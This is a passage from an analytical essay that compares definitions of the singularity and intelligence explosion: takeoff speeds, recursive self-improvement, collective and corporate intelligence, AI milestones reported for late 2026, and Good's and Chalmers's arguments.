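Despite its name, Vinge's strong superhumanity also belongs at this level of the scale, because it describes a kind of mind and doesn't require that mind to build another.

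Adding a time limit to the surpassing claim doesn't make it the strong version either. Transpolitica's chapter *What is the Singularity?* defines the singularity as a radical break in history that begins when AIs become comprehensively more intelligent than humans, takes a decade at most, and has an outcome that is practically impossible to foresee. The chapter discusses AIs that improve themselves, but the definition doesn't require them. It would still apply if human engineers built the superhuman AIs and those AIs then transformed the world within ten years.

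The chapter also quotes a 1951 prediction by the computing pioneer Alan Turing, made fourteen years before Good's paper. Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He added that machines could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. This comes close to the strong version, except that Turing's machines improve through conversation rather than by designing better machines.

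### Adding self-improvement

Chalmers's core sense of "singularity" is an intelligence explosion through the recursive process that Good described. It does not require a speed explosion or require anything to become infinite. He calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" if it is superintelligent. The surpassing claim is that there will be AI+, and the strong version is that AI+ will soon lead to AI++ by improving on itself.

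The strong version requires more than self-improvement. Yudkowsky explained the difference in an essay first published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). The essay divides believers in a singularity into three schools, which he called Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, and gives each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

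The Intelligence Explosion school's core claim is that technology able to make minds smarter than the smartest humans would create a feedback loop. For example, people with computers linked to their brains would probably use their extra intelligence to design better links. This loop could run slowly or die out.

The school's strong claim is that the loop "goes FOOM", like a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led on average to only 0.9 others, a single improvement would produce a total of ten, counting itself, and then the process would stop. Above an average of one, improvements keep multiplying until something else limits them. Yudkowsky expected the process to run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons and to create superintelligence before it reached any physical limit. This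 is the strong version with an added claim about speed.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses "recursive self-improvement" for every loop in which AI helps build better AI, including loops that explode, only multiply the speed of progress, or fizzle out. Evidence that an AI company's models now help build their successors therefore shows that a loop exists, but not which kind it is. The "larval version" that Altman described in 2025 could still turn out to be any of these.

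There is also no agreed threshold for how far a machine must surpass human intelligence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, found that most advocates imagine a machine several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. Two of them, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Chalmers compares the gap to the one between a human and a mouse, without giving a number.

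Thorstad formulates and then criticises a version of the hypothesis that requires growth to accelerate and to stay fast until AI firmly controls human destiny. Steady doubling, such as a rise from 1 to 2 and then to 4, counts as acceleration if one measures the amount added each time, but not if one measures the percentage increase. The strong version doesn't need the percentage to rise, since ten doublings at a constant pace multiply intelligence by 1,024.

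Rosenbloom's definition of an "intelligence singularity" requires an artificial being to become superhumanly intelligent and to start a series of artificial successors, each better than the last by a percentage that never falls. This is looser than the strong version in one respect, because it sets no time limit. If each generation took ten years and brought a 1% improvement, the series would meet his definition but take about 7,000 years to produce a thousandfold gain.

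The definition is stricter in another respect. If an AI multiplied its intelligence a thousandfold within a year and then ran out of improvements, the percentage would fall to zero. No intelligence singularity would have occurred by Rosenbloom's definition, even though the AI had become far more intelligent than people.

### Growth to infinity

In Chalmers's very strict sense, a singularity is a point at which speed and intelligence both go to infinity. He illustrates this by adding increases in intelligence to the speed explosion. If a superhuman machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor can do the same, then infinitely many generations fit into four years.

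The rapid growth in this example comes mostly from speed. When the tenth successor appears, about a day and a half before the four years are up, it is a thousand times as fast as the original machine but only 2.6 times as intelligent. All the remaining growth happens in that last day and a half. If each generation were 10% more intelligent but no faster, a thousandfold gain in intelligence would take about 145 years.

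Kendiukhov defines a strong singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. People disagree about how to measure machine intelligence and what level counts as a singularity. He chose this definition to avoid arguments about thresholds, since a quantity that goes to infinity passes any level someone chooses. He concludes that if the strong singularity happens, every other singularity does too.

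This is true of singularities defined as reaching some level of intelligence, but not of every other kind. The definition doesn't require machines to cause their own improvement, and in Kremer's population model, ordinary people produce a curve that goes to infinity. It also doesn't require the growth to be quick, since a curve could take a thousand years to get from the human level to infinity. A curve that keeps accelerating to infinity never reaches the midpoint after which Modis expects progress to slow.

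In Kendiukhov's model, though not in his definition, AI takes over the work of designing AI once it reaches the human level. In his worked example, its level then goes to infinity in about two years. The very strong version has to include the strong version explicitly, because reaching infinity at a finite date doesn't guarantee that the strong version holds.

Kendiukhov acknowledges that no real machine could become infinitely intelligent, and Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a literal singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* questions whether anyone in the field expects one. People who use these models usually claim only that a hyperbolic curve will fit much of the growth better than other simple curves before it fails, as von Foerster's population formula eventually did.

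The very strong version is therefore a claim about the path that intelligence takes, not about where it ends up. Imagine two AIs that start at the human level and stop at 1,024 times human ability, which each reaches by doubling its ability ten times:

- The first AI doubles its ability once a month, so it takes ten months. Its growth is exponential, so it satisfies the strong version but not the very strong one.
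- The second AI takes one month over its first doubling, half a month over the next, a quarter over the one after that, and so on. Its curve reaches infinity at the end of the second month. The AI follows the curve until about an hour and a half before that moment and then stops. This fits the very strong version, if the version is a claim about a model that holds until something intervenes.

Growth can also keep speeding up without ever reaching infinity, as in Kurzweil's double exponential model. An AI that grew this way might have 10 times human ability after one year, 100 times after two, 10,000 times after three and 100 million times after four. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that researchers have neglected this kind of growth because the standard equation goes directly from exponential growth to growth that reaches infinity.

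Hutter also raised the problem that an infinity may come from the choice of scale. Suppose perfect chess play counts as an intelligence of 1, and a program improves steadily towards it. If the program's score is I, someone could instead measure its intelligence as 1/(1 − I). The program then scores 10 when I is 0.9, 100 when I is 0.99 and 1,000 when I is 0.999. This new score goes to infinity as the program's play approaches perfection, even though the program plays the same moves whichever scale is used.

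A change of scale like this cannot affect the surpassing claim, because the better player always has the higher score. It can affect whether one player is "far" ahead of another, which matters for the strong version, and whether growth goes to infinity, which determines whether the very strong version is true. The more ambitious the claim, the more it depends on a meaningful scale of intelligence. A hyperbolic curve fitted to test scores would be weak evidence for the very strong version unless we had an independent reason to trust the units.

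### Hard and soft takeoff

A takeoff is the passage from human-level to far superhuman intelligence. A hard takeoff takes hours to months, and a soft takeoff takes years to decades. LessWrong's "strong version" is a hard takeoff. The strong version on the scale used here requires only that people are "soon" far behind, so a soft takeoff can also satisfy it.

Thorstad calculates that an AI that reached the human level and then doubled its intelligence every two years would take twenty years to become a thousand times as intelligent. Chalmers reads "soon after" as within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable, so this slow transition satisfies the strong version by his standard. If the AI doubled its intelligence every three days, the same growth would take a month, which would be a hard takeoff. At a growth rate of 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years, which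 is too long for the strong version on any ordinary reading of "soon".

A hard takeoff can also happen without the strong version because, as AISafety.info points out, it doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Human engineers might discover a training method that takes AI from below the human level to far above it in a single step. Yudkowsky, who did most to popularise the idea of explosive self-improvement, now thinks that ordinary improvements by people may cause very large leaps before that happens.

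According to AISafety.info, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff. The word "slow" is misleading, because he predicts hyperbolic growth, which can become extremely fast without any sudden jump. His position seems closer to the very strong version than the positions of many people who expect a sudden jump.

Growth to infinity doesn't imply the fastest kind of takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years. Thorstad describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. The whole process is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition, although the growth from a thousand times the starting level to infinity takes only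 about three days.

Sandberg treats speed as a separate dimension. A singularity might unfold as quickly as computers run, as quickly as people develop new hardware, or over a human or historical timescale. He also distinguishes a local singularity, in which a single system or small group pulls far ahead of everyone else, from a global one, in which the whole economy advances together. The strong version is compatible with any combination of these, provided the historical timescale doesn't stretch to centuries.

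The speed of a takeoff still affects what people could do about it. In 2005 Vinge described a hard takeoff as one that might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He compared it to a natural disaster, possibly beyond any rational planning, but saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff. Hard takeoff therefore deserves separate discussion, but it should not be part of the definition, because people who find a takeoff of a few days absurd might then think they had also refuted the intelligence explosion.

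### Comparing the labels

Neither "intellectual singularity" nor "very strong version" is a standard term. The closest early phrase comes from Vinge, who called the singularity "an intellectual transition" in a passage from his 1983 *Omni* piece that Transpolitica quotes. "Intelligence singularity" has two meanings in the literature. Hutter uses it to mean infinite intelligence in finite time, and Rosenbloom uses it to mean a series of ever better artificial beings. Hutter uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level.

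| Author | Label | Exact condition | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Weak superhumanity | A human-equivalent mind runs much faster | Below the surpassing claim |
| Vinge | Strong superhumanity | A mind exceeds the human mind in more than speed | Surpassing claim |
| Chalmers | Loose sense | Ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences | Weaker |
| Chalmers | Core sense | An intelligence explosion occurs through Good's recursive process | Strong version |
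| Chalmers | Very strict sense | Speed and intelligence go to infinity | Very strong version |
| Yudkowsky | Accelerating Change, core claim | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up | Weaker |
| Yudkowsky | Accelerating Change, strong claim | Change follows smooth curves that allow fairly precise forecasts | Weaker |
| Yudkowsky | Event Horizon, core claim | Technology improves on human intelligence and makes the future different in kind | Surpassing claim |
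| Yudkowsky | Event Horizon, strong claim | The future after smarter-than-human intelligence is absolutely unpredictable | Surpassing claim, plus a limit on forecasting |
| Yudkowsky | Intelligence Explosion, core claim | Smarter minds use their intelligence to become smarter still | Between the surpassing claim and the strong version |
| Yudkowsky | Intelligence Explosion, strong claim | Each improvement causes more than one other, and superintelligence follows rapidly | Strong version with a hard takeoff |
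| LessWrong | Strong version | Capability leaps ahead very quickly once feedback begins | Strong version with a hard takeoff |
| Kendiukhov | Weak singularity | Machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence | Surpassing claim |
| Kendiukhov | Strong singularity | Machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time | Very strong version, if machines drive the growth and it is quick |
| Hutter | Intelligence explosion | Intelligence rises rapidly far beyond the human level | Strong version, if the new intelligence drives the growth |
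| Hutter | Intelligence singularity | Intelligence becomes infinite in finite time | Very strong version, on the same conditions as Kendiukhov's |
| Rosenbloom | Intelligence singularity | A superhuman artificial being starts a series of successors, each better by a percentage that never falls | Strong version, if the series soon leaves people far behind |
| Thorstad | Singularity hypothesis | Self-improving AI grows at an accelerating rate until it controls human destiny | Strong version |
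| Transpolitica | The Singularity | AIs far more intelligent than humans cause a radical, unforeseeable break within about a decade | Surpassing claim, plus a time limit |

Unlike the versions on the scale, Yudkowsky's strong claims don't form an ordered series. He argued that the core claims of his three schools support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. The strong claims about accelerating change and the prediction horizon conflict with each other. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim also conflicts with the one about accelerating change, because it implies that progress will be much faster than Moore's law predicts once smarter-than-human AI arrives.

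The strong Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims are also hard to reconcile. If the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can be confident that a rapid ascent to superintelligence will follow. Vinge himself predicted, as the strong version requires, that superhuman minds would create more intelligent ones on ever shorter timescales, so he cannot have thought that the future would be entirely unpredictable.

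## What counts as surpassing human intelligence

A claim that something surpasses human intelligence could refer to a single machine, a large group of machines, or people and machines together. The standard could be a typical person, the best expert in every field, or all of humanity. Nothing has come close to meeting the strictest version of the claim, but the loosest has been true for thousands of years, because any well-organised group can do things that none of its members could do alone.

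### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's example of a software copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours would give it about four and a half years of uninterrupted thought.

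A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. According to the EA Forum, Bostrom requires the group's overall performance across many very general domains to vastly exceed that of any current system. A million AI researchers who shared every result instantly might qualify.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, which makes it close to Vinge's strong superhumanity. Bostrom explains it by comparing people with other animals. Chimpanzees could not work out why eclipses happen, however many there were or however long they had.

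*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to this part of the book, compares the three forms to a baker who bakes cakes faster, bakes more of them or bakes better ones. It suggests that adding minds helps less than speeding one up. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times as quickly, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would. A fast mind could also do each member's share of a group's work in turn, without meetings.

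Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same things. But on Chalmers's definition of intelligence, a speed superintelligence doesn't surpass human intelligence until it builds something better than itself.

### Collective minds

In one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, a large computer network and its users might "wake up". Nobody would have to design such a mind, and it would not be located in any one machine.

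The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and others have developed a similar idea, the global brain, in which people and computers act like the neurons of a single brain and the internet connects them. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, describe society as a super-organism whose members include people, self-driving cars, companies and cities. They think how these members interact matters far more than what each one is like. The super-organism becomes more intelligent through a feedback loop, in which people who understand their surroundings better can change them more, and the new surroundings give them more to understand. Farming, for example, led to larger settlements, where people learned more because they had to work out how to store goods, manage waste and trade with strangers.

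Veitas and Weinbaum call this "intelligence expansion", a term that covers gradual growth as well as explosions. They say it began with the first toolmakers, about 2.5 million years ago. A super-organism like this surpassed its individual members long before computers existed, so its existence is no reason to expect anything special this century. Their account seems closest to accelerating change.

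Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of groups, not from upgrades to individual brains. They therefore think the usual picture of one enormous mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong". Language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, and in that sense the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe.

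They also have experimental evidence from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, they found that the chain of thought resembled a debate between several speakers who questioned and corrected one another. By encouraging these debates, they showed that the debates explained the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. The debates became more common when developers rewarded only correct answers, even though nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves.

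The historical argument leaves out the brain. Living in groups may explain why our ancestors evolved larger brains, but those brains still mattered, since chimpanzees don't develop writing when they live in larger groups. The experiments are good evidence that debate improves reasoning, but each debate took place inside a single model. One company could own that model, run a million copies of it and keep every improvement secret. Intelligence would then be social, as Evans and colleagues expect, but a single organisation would control all of it.

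### One system or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one project could pull ahead of everyone else, first on a blog in 2008 and then in a live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. Both men expected machines to take over more of the world's thinking, but they disagreed about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would dominate more of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had.

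Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team adds a deep insight of its own to published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. His best argument was that intelligence is the source of all other technology, so a change in intelligence matters more than any single invention. He therefore saw the rise of the human brain as the closest precedent, rather than the Industrial Revolution. He also thought that an AI project would lose little by working alone, unlike a country that cut itself off from world trade. AI projects wrote most of their own code and rarely used one another's work, much as species don't exchange genes.

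Hanson's best argument was that people had already tried something similar with ordinary tools. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to build better tools, over and over, until it can take over most industries. The inventor Douglas Engelbart came close to this plan in 1962, when he proposed using computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that an effective tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

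He added that first movers had gained less from each revolution than from the one before. The first humans displaced nearly all their rivals. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and the other half from their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh industrialised early but still depended on trade with the rest of Europe. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, he observed that land around New York is worth trillions of dollars mainly because people want to be near the other people there, and a rival city with a better street plan would still lack those people.

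Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because the results of his work did not feed back strongly enough into the work itself. For example, a computer mouse makes a programmer's work easier but doesn't improve their brain.

Hanson turned out to be largely right about how AI progresses. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his later description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team makes "a big innovation in AI software architecture". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, finds that AI algorithms have become more efficient largely through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Leading AI projects have also become much too expensive for a small team.

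But this history may not be a good guide once AI does the research. A company with enough AI researchers could produce thousands of small insights by itself and publish none of them. Its lead would then depend on whether its competitors had similar systems, which is hard to judge by analogy with farming. Hanson accepted a small chance that Yudkowsky was right and was glad someone was working on it.

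### A person, an expert or everyone

The lowest threshold for surpassing human intelligence is the ability of a typical person. Genewein and colleagues use this threshold to define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks.

A higher threshold is to match the best expert in every field. No human has ever met it, since the best mathematician is not also the best surgeon. A machine that only equalled each expert would surpass every individual in breadth. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

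The highest threshold is the combined intelligence of all humanity, which Kurzweil uses for his date of 2045. Genewein and colleagues set a similar standard for superintelligence. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would have to reliably outperform this group on virtually every task, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

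The standard specifies 2010 because better technology makes people more capable, which raises the threshold. With no limit on technology, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Bostrom also ties his threshold for collective superintelligence to the early 21st century. He thinks humanity today might already seem close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene.

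*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, offers another way to compare a machine with the whole of humanity. It calls an agent "efficient" if nobody can predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong or think of a better strategy for reaching its goals. Such an agent could still make mistakes, but people could not predict them.

Evans and colleagues object that "human scale" is unclear because human intelligence is already collective. A person who grew up without language, school or books would fail most of the tests we use to compare people with machines. Even the lowest threshold therefore depends on thousands of years of other people's work. This is a good reason not to treat the human level as a fixed property of the brain, but we can still give a person and a machine the same task and see which does better.

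The two higher thresholds may be close together for machines. A human expert takes decades to train, but anyone with enough computers could copy an expert-level AI ten thousand times. If the AI were expert in every field, the copies would form a research community. They would surpass a single copy only to the extent that adding members makes a group more intelligent.

### Companies and science

Kuipers (2012) argues that artificial intelligent agents already exist in the form of corporations. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* makes a similar case and counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. Companies do outperform individuals at some kinds of thinking. As Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out, Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could.

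Specialists can work on different parts of an aircraft design at the same time, but other tasks can't be divided this way. A company that had to play the board game Go in 2010 would have done best to let its strongest player play alone. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the rest of the world, whose players cooperated over the internet.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, built a simple model of what a group gains by choosing its best idea. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, each person has one idea, and the quality of the ideas averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. Miles reports that the best idea from a hundred people averages about 125, and the best from a thousand about 135. His stated assumptions actually give higher figures:

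| People | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 10,000 | 177 |

Each tenfold increase in people still adds less than the one before, as Miles describes. Real groups do worse than the model because their members tend to have similar ideas and someone has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised commentators with its 37th move in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake but more or less won the game. A company of human players would probably have rejected it even if someone had suggested it.

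Companies also have no advantage in reaction time. Miles compares them to a disk full of data sent by post, which delivers an enormous amount of information but takes days to arrive. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* notes that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute. It adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, which Einstein did largely alone.

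The scientific community is a harder test because it covers nearly every field. It meets the expert threshold almost automatically, since most of the best experts belong to it. But it cannot surpass humanity as a whole, because it is part of humanity.

People do not usually call companies or the scientific community superintelligent, partly because of how the term is defined. Bostrom requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform every existing group, so no existing group can qualify. This definition may seem to avoid the question. If passing the human level is supposed to start an intelligence explosion, we should ask why organisations that passed it long ago have not started one.

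A better reason, from Arbital, is that a company runs on human brains and cannot redesign them. It can hire better people and reorganise them, but attempts to improve its collective thinking often just add bureaucracy. Companies and scientific communities therefore meet a loose standard for surpassing human intelligence, but not the strong one.

To keep the comparison simple, Miles left out companies that use AI. AI companies are now the most important exception to Arbital's argument, because they can redesign the systems that do a growing share of their work.

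### AI in late 2026

Comparing a group of machines with a single person can be as misleading as comparing Boeing with one engineer. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work in total, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. It is fairer to compare the agents with the mathematicians who had worked on the problem for decades without solving it.

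It is less clear who should get the credit for surpassing them. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof of blowup without an outside force, which Terence Tao (2026) discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* They relied heavily on AI, so their proof is a joint achievement of people and machines.

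Also in November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. AI systems, alone or with people, have now solved these problems, which people had failed to solve without them. But this doesn't show that AI has surpassed humanity in mathematics as a whole, because successes attract more attention than failed attempts. The standard of Genewein and colleagues would also require giving tens of thousands of mathematicians ten years to work on one of these problems, which nobody has done.

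Programming provides more evidence. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is at least 25 lines a minute, day and night, which no single programmer could match. In another case, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them. Both tasks divide easily into parts, so a large enough company might also have managed them, though more slowly.

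Some leading models are much weaker at recognising what they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). In its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, the figure was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

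Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions, but one guesses on 59% of the rest and the other on 4%. If those guesses are all wrong, the first model gives 236 wrong answers, or 28% of all its answers, while the second gives 16, or less than 3%. An expert who bluffed as often as the first model would be hard to trust, however knowledgeable. The low figure for Gemini 4 Argon suggests that this is a weakness of particular models rather than of AI in general.

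| Domain | Surpasses a typical person? | Surpasses the best expert? | Surpasses humanity together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly, since a team plays little better than its best member |
| Proving theorems | Yes | Yes, on some open problems | On a few famous problems |
| Programming | Yes | Yes in speed, less clearly in quality | Not shown |
| Recognising what it doesn't know | Depends on the model | Unlikely for the models that guess most | Not shown |
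| Cognitive work as a whole | Not yet, according to Genewein and colleagues | No | No |

AI has therefore passed the highest threshold in a few areas before clearly passing the lowest one in all of them. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, so there may never be a machine whose abilities are all at the human level.

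### Whether anyone could tell

Hutter doubts that people could always recognise an intelligence greater than their own, as these comparisons assume. The inhabitants of his virtual world, who can't notice a speed-up that they share with their surroundings, might also miss a real gain in intelligence. If extra computing power were used to add more inhabitants, each would have the same limited computing power as before, and only the society as a whole might become far more intelligent. Hutter isn't sure that it would, because although an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, nobody knows whether a colony would keep getting more intelligent as it grew without limit.

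At first, people outside the virtual world could record events and replay them in slow motion, although they would fall further and further behind. Later they could measure only rough statistics. Hutter adds that an advanced society would probably compress its information to save space, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. He asks in what sense an intelligence explosion would have happened if neither the inhabitants nor the outsiders could perceive it.

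His answer is to measure intelligence in a way that doesn't depend on an observer. He and the AI researcher Shane Legg defined it as an agent's average performance across all tasks that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. Scores run from 0 to 1. AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score.

The measure is precise in theory, but nobody knows where humans fall on it. Machines could become incomprehensibly more intelligent than we are if we are near the bottom, but only somewhat more intelligent if we are near the top, even with enormous computing power. Hutter doubts that we are near the top but can't rule it out. He also points out that a tiny lead could still be decisive, as in a race won by a split second.

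Hutter's outsiders are watching a society that has no reason to explain itself to them, whereas today's AI systems mostly work for people, who can often check answers they could not have found themselves. A computer can verify every step of a proof even if no mathematician understands it yet. Other work is harder to check. Anyone can tell that a rocket design is bad after the rocket explodes, but as Miles observes, recognising a bad design in advance takes much the same skill as producing a good one. If AI surpasses people at political or business strategy, we may recognise it much later than we did in mathematics, or never agree that it has happened.

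## The argument from human-level machines to an intelligence explosion

The main argument for the strong version of the singularity is the one that Good made in 1965. Written out as steps, Good's argument is short:

1. There will be an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
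4. An intelligence explosion would therefore follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two. Step 4 needs several further premises, which Good left unstated:

- The machine can design something better than itself, as well as something better than people can design.
- Its successors can do the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this repetition is only implicit in Good's argument.
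- The improvements add up to a large total.
- Each machine actually builds the successor that it could build.
- Each generation takes little enough time for the result to be an explosion.

Good had already considered some of these gaps in earlier papers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one. This is a weaker requirement than the 1965 definition, because such a machine need not surpass anyone at politics or poetry.

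In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much on one with the latent intelligence of a baby. With a little more money, they would build a baby Newton, educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

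Good also wondered whether machine intelligence had a ceiling. He suggested that a brain above a certain size might become unmanageable, as an overgrown business does, which would explain why people are no cleverer than they are. He preferred a simpler explanation, that a bigger head would make people top-heavy. A machine would not have that problem, and he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

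### Chalmers's version

Chalmers states most of what Good left out. With AI for human-level systems, AI+ for more intelligent ones and AI++ for superintelligence, he argues in three steps:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Each premise and the conclusion are qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

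Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a good objection to the evolutionary argument. Intelligence might evolve on only one planet in a trillion, and anyone who asks how it evolved must live on such a planet. Our existence therefore doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce. Octopuses are better evidence, since they evolved a good deal of intelligence separately from us. In his reply to critics, Chalmers takes the objection seriously enough to make brain simulation his main argument.

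The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible in any obvious way. Brain simulation isn't either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all seem extendible. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit, but Chalmers needs only a small extension for this premise, from AI to AI+.

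In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) questioned whether we should expect to improve a learning algorithm soon after it produced human-level AI. He wrote that progress in algorithms had been slow and that machine learning systems often reach a level on a task beyond which no adjustment helps. Yet he attributed the then-recent progress in speech recognition and computer vision largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks, which are extensions of an existing method. Ten more years of increases in size and improvements to algorithms have taken neural networks from recognising speech to solving famous open problems in mathematics.

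Walsh expected AI to surpass people in 30 or 40 years, but he rejected the strong version of the singularity. His main dispute is therefore with the amplification premise.

### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise depends on how a system's intelligence relates to the intelligence of what it can design. Under Chalmers's proportionality thesis, multiplying a system's intelligence by some factor multiplies the highest intelligence it can design by at least the same factor.

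Suppose people score 100 and can design a system that scores 110. This system is 10% more intelligent than people, so the thesis implies that it can design one that scores at least 121. The next can score 133, and the 49th system will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. In general, if each system is δ times as intelligent as its designer, the nth system has an intelligence of

I(n) = δⁿ × I(0)

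where I(0) is the human level.

The argument would still work with a somewhat weaker thesis. If each gain were 5% instead of 10%, a hundredfold increase would take 95 generations. The argument requires D to stay above I by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly. Chalmers also points out that the thesis need only hold for one type of AI, over as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

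His evidence for it is thin. He notes that small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing did not design a mind more intelligent than his own, so the example is about invention in general. It also compares one exceptional success with the ordinary output of everyone else.

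Chalmers admits that the success of his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it. Thorstad later examined it and concluded that the growth the argument requires is scientifically implausible.

A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a good test of the reasoning. A superteacher would be better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this would happen. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and teachers can't raise the limits set by their pupils' brains.

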